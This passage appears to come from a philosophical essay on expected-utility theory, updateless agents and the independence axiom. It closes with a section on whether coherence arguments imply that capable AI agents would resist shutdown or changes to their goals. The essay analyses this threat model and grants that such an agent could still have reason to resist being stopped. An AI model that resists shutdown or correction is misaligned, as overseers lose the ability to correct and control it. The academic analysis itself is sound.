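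Scott Garrabrant drew on this idea in a 2022 comment that called expected utility maximisation "a mistake". Garrabrant objected that arguments for utility require agents to stop caring about worlds they have ruled out. Updateless agents go on caring about those worlds, so the arguments don't apply to them.

The objection applies to several of the arguments. Hammond's proof and the upfront pump both require the agent to ignore the branch where E did not occur, and Fallenstein's analogy requires it to compare plans as it would after hearing the news. The objection applies less clearly to Samuelson's argument, which concerns lotteries as the agent sees them before any observation. The weakness of that argument is its inference from the prizes being mutually exclusive to a rule for combining them.

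Even if Garrabrant is right about all of the arguments, it doesn't follow that expected utility is wrong, because an expected-utility maximiser can be updateless. Such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging because it compares the expected utilities of whole policies. This doesn't violate independence, since paying on tails changes what the agent gets on heads. In the running example, where nobody predicts its choice, the agent can still care about the branch where E did not occur without changing how it ranks A and B.

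*On The Independence Axiom* therefore goes too far in treating updating and independence as formally the same. An updateless agent can rank its policies by expected utility or by a rank-dependent formula. If it uses the rank-dependent formula, it takes B after E even though it would take A in a fresh choice. Being updateless allows this pattern and explains how the agent could act on it without regret, but gives the agent no reason to have such preferences. Dai's theory used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics, though Dai called this a temporary placeholder.

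### The claim that capable AI agents must maximise expected utility

Some writers on AI safety have used the case for expected utility to predict how advanced AI agents will behave. They hold that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts like an expected-utility maximiser. They infer that capable agents, which would avoid such strategies, would maximise expected utility and probably resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that none of the cited theorems shows that agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, doesn't show that an agent will lose anything by violating the axioms.

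Thornley is right about that theorem, and whole-plan evaluation is a counterexample to the general claim. Armstrong's result on weak pumps comes closer to supporting the prediction, but it applies to agents that judge each trade separately, and a capable agent might not do so. The worry about shutdown remains, because an AI agent with rank-dependent preferences could still have a best complete plan and a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it from carrying that plan out.
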